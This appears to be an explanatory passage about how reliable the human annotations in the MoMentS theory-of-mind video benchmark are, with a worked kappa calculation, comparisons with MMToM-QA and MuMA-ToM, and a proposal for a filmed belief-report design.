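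In MoMentS, one annotator wrote each question and its correct answer. Other annotators wrote the wrong options and flagged questions that seemed too subjective. When three people answered the sample of 100 questions, they agreed with one another 80% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this. If chance agreement is 25%, as with random choices among four options, then

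κ = (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.73

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Villa-Cueva and colleagues report 0.733, which they describe as substantial agreement. But a majority of viewers chose the official answer to only 91 of the 100 questions, compared with all the sampled questions in MMToM-QA and 98.9% in MuMA-ToM. On the other nine, the viewers or the annotator may have misread the scene. Agreement may also depend on culture, since the annotators were from Canada and Mexico and most of the films are in English.

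These limits don't explain the gap between models and people, because both are scored against the same answer key. They matter more as models improve, because a model that scored 95% on MoMentS might understand the characters better than most viewers do, or might only be better at predicting what the annotators would write.

Researchers can recover some certainty by controlling the situation instead of the person. Jin and colleagues assigned goals to their players, and games like *One Night Ultimate Werewolf* assign roles. A filmed version of MMToM-QA could ask volunteers to find an object in a real kitchen and to say, before opening each cupboard, what they expect to find there. This would combine real faces and movements with a direct report of each belief, although people may search less naturally if they have to keep saying what they expect.
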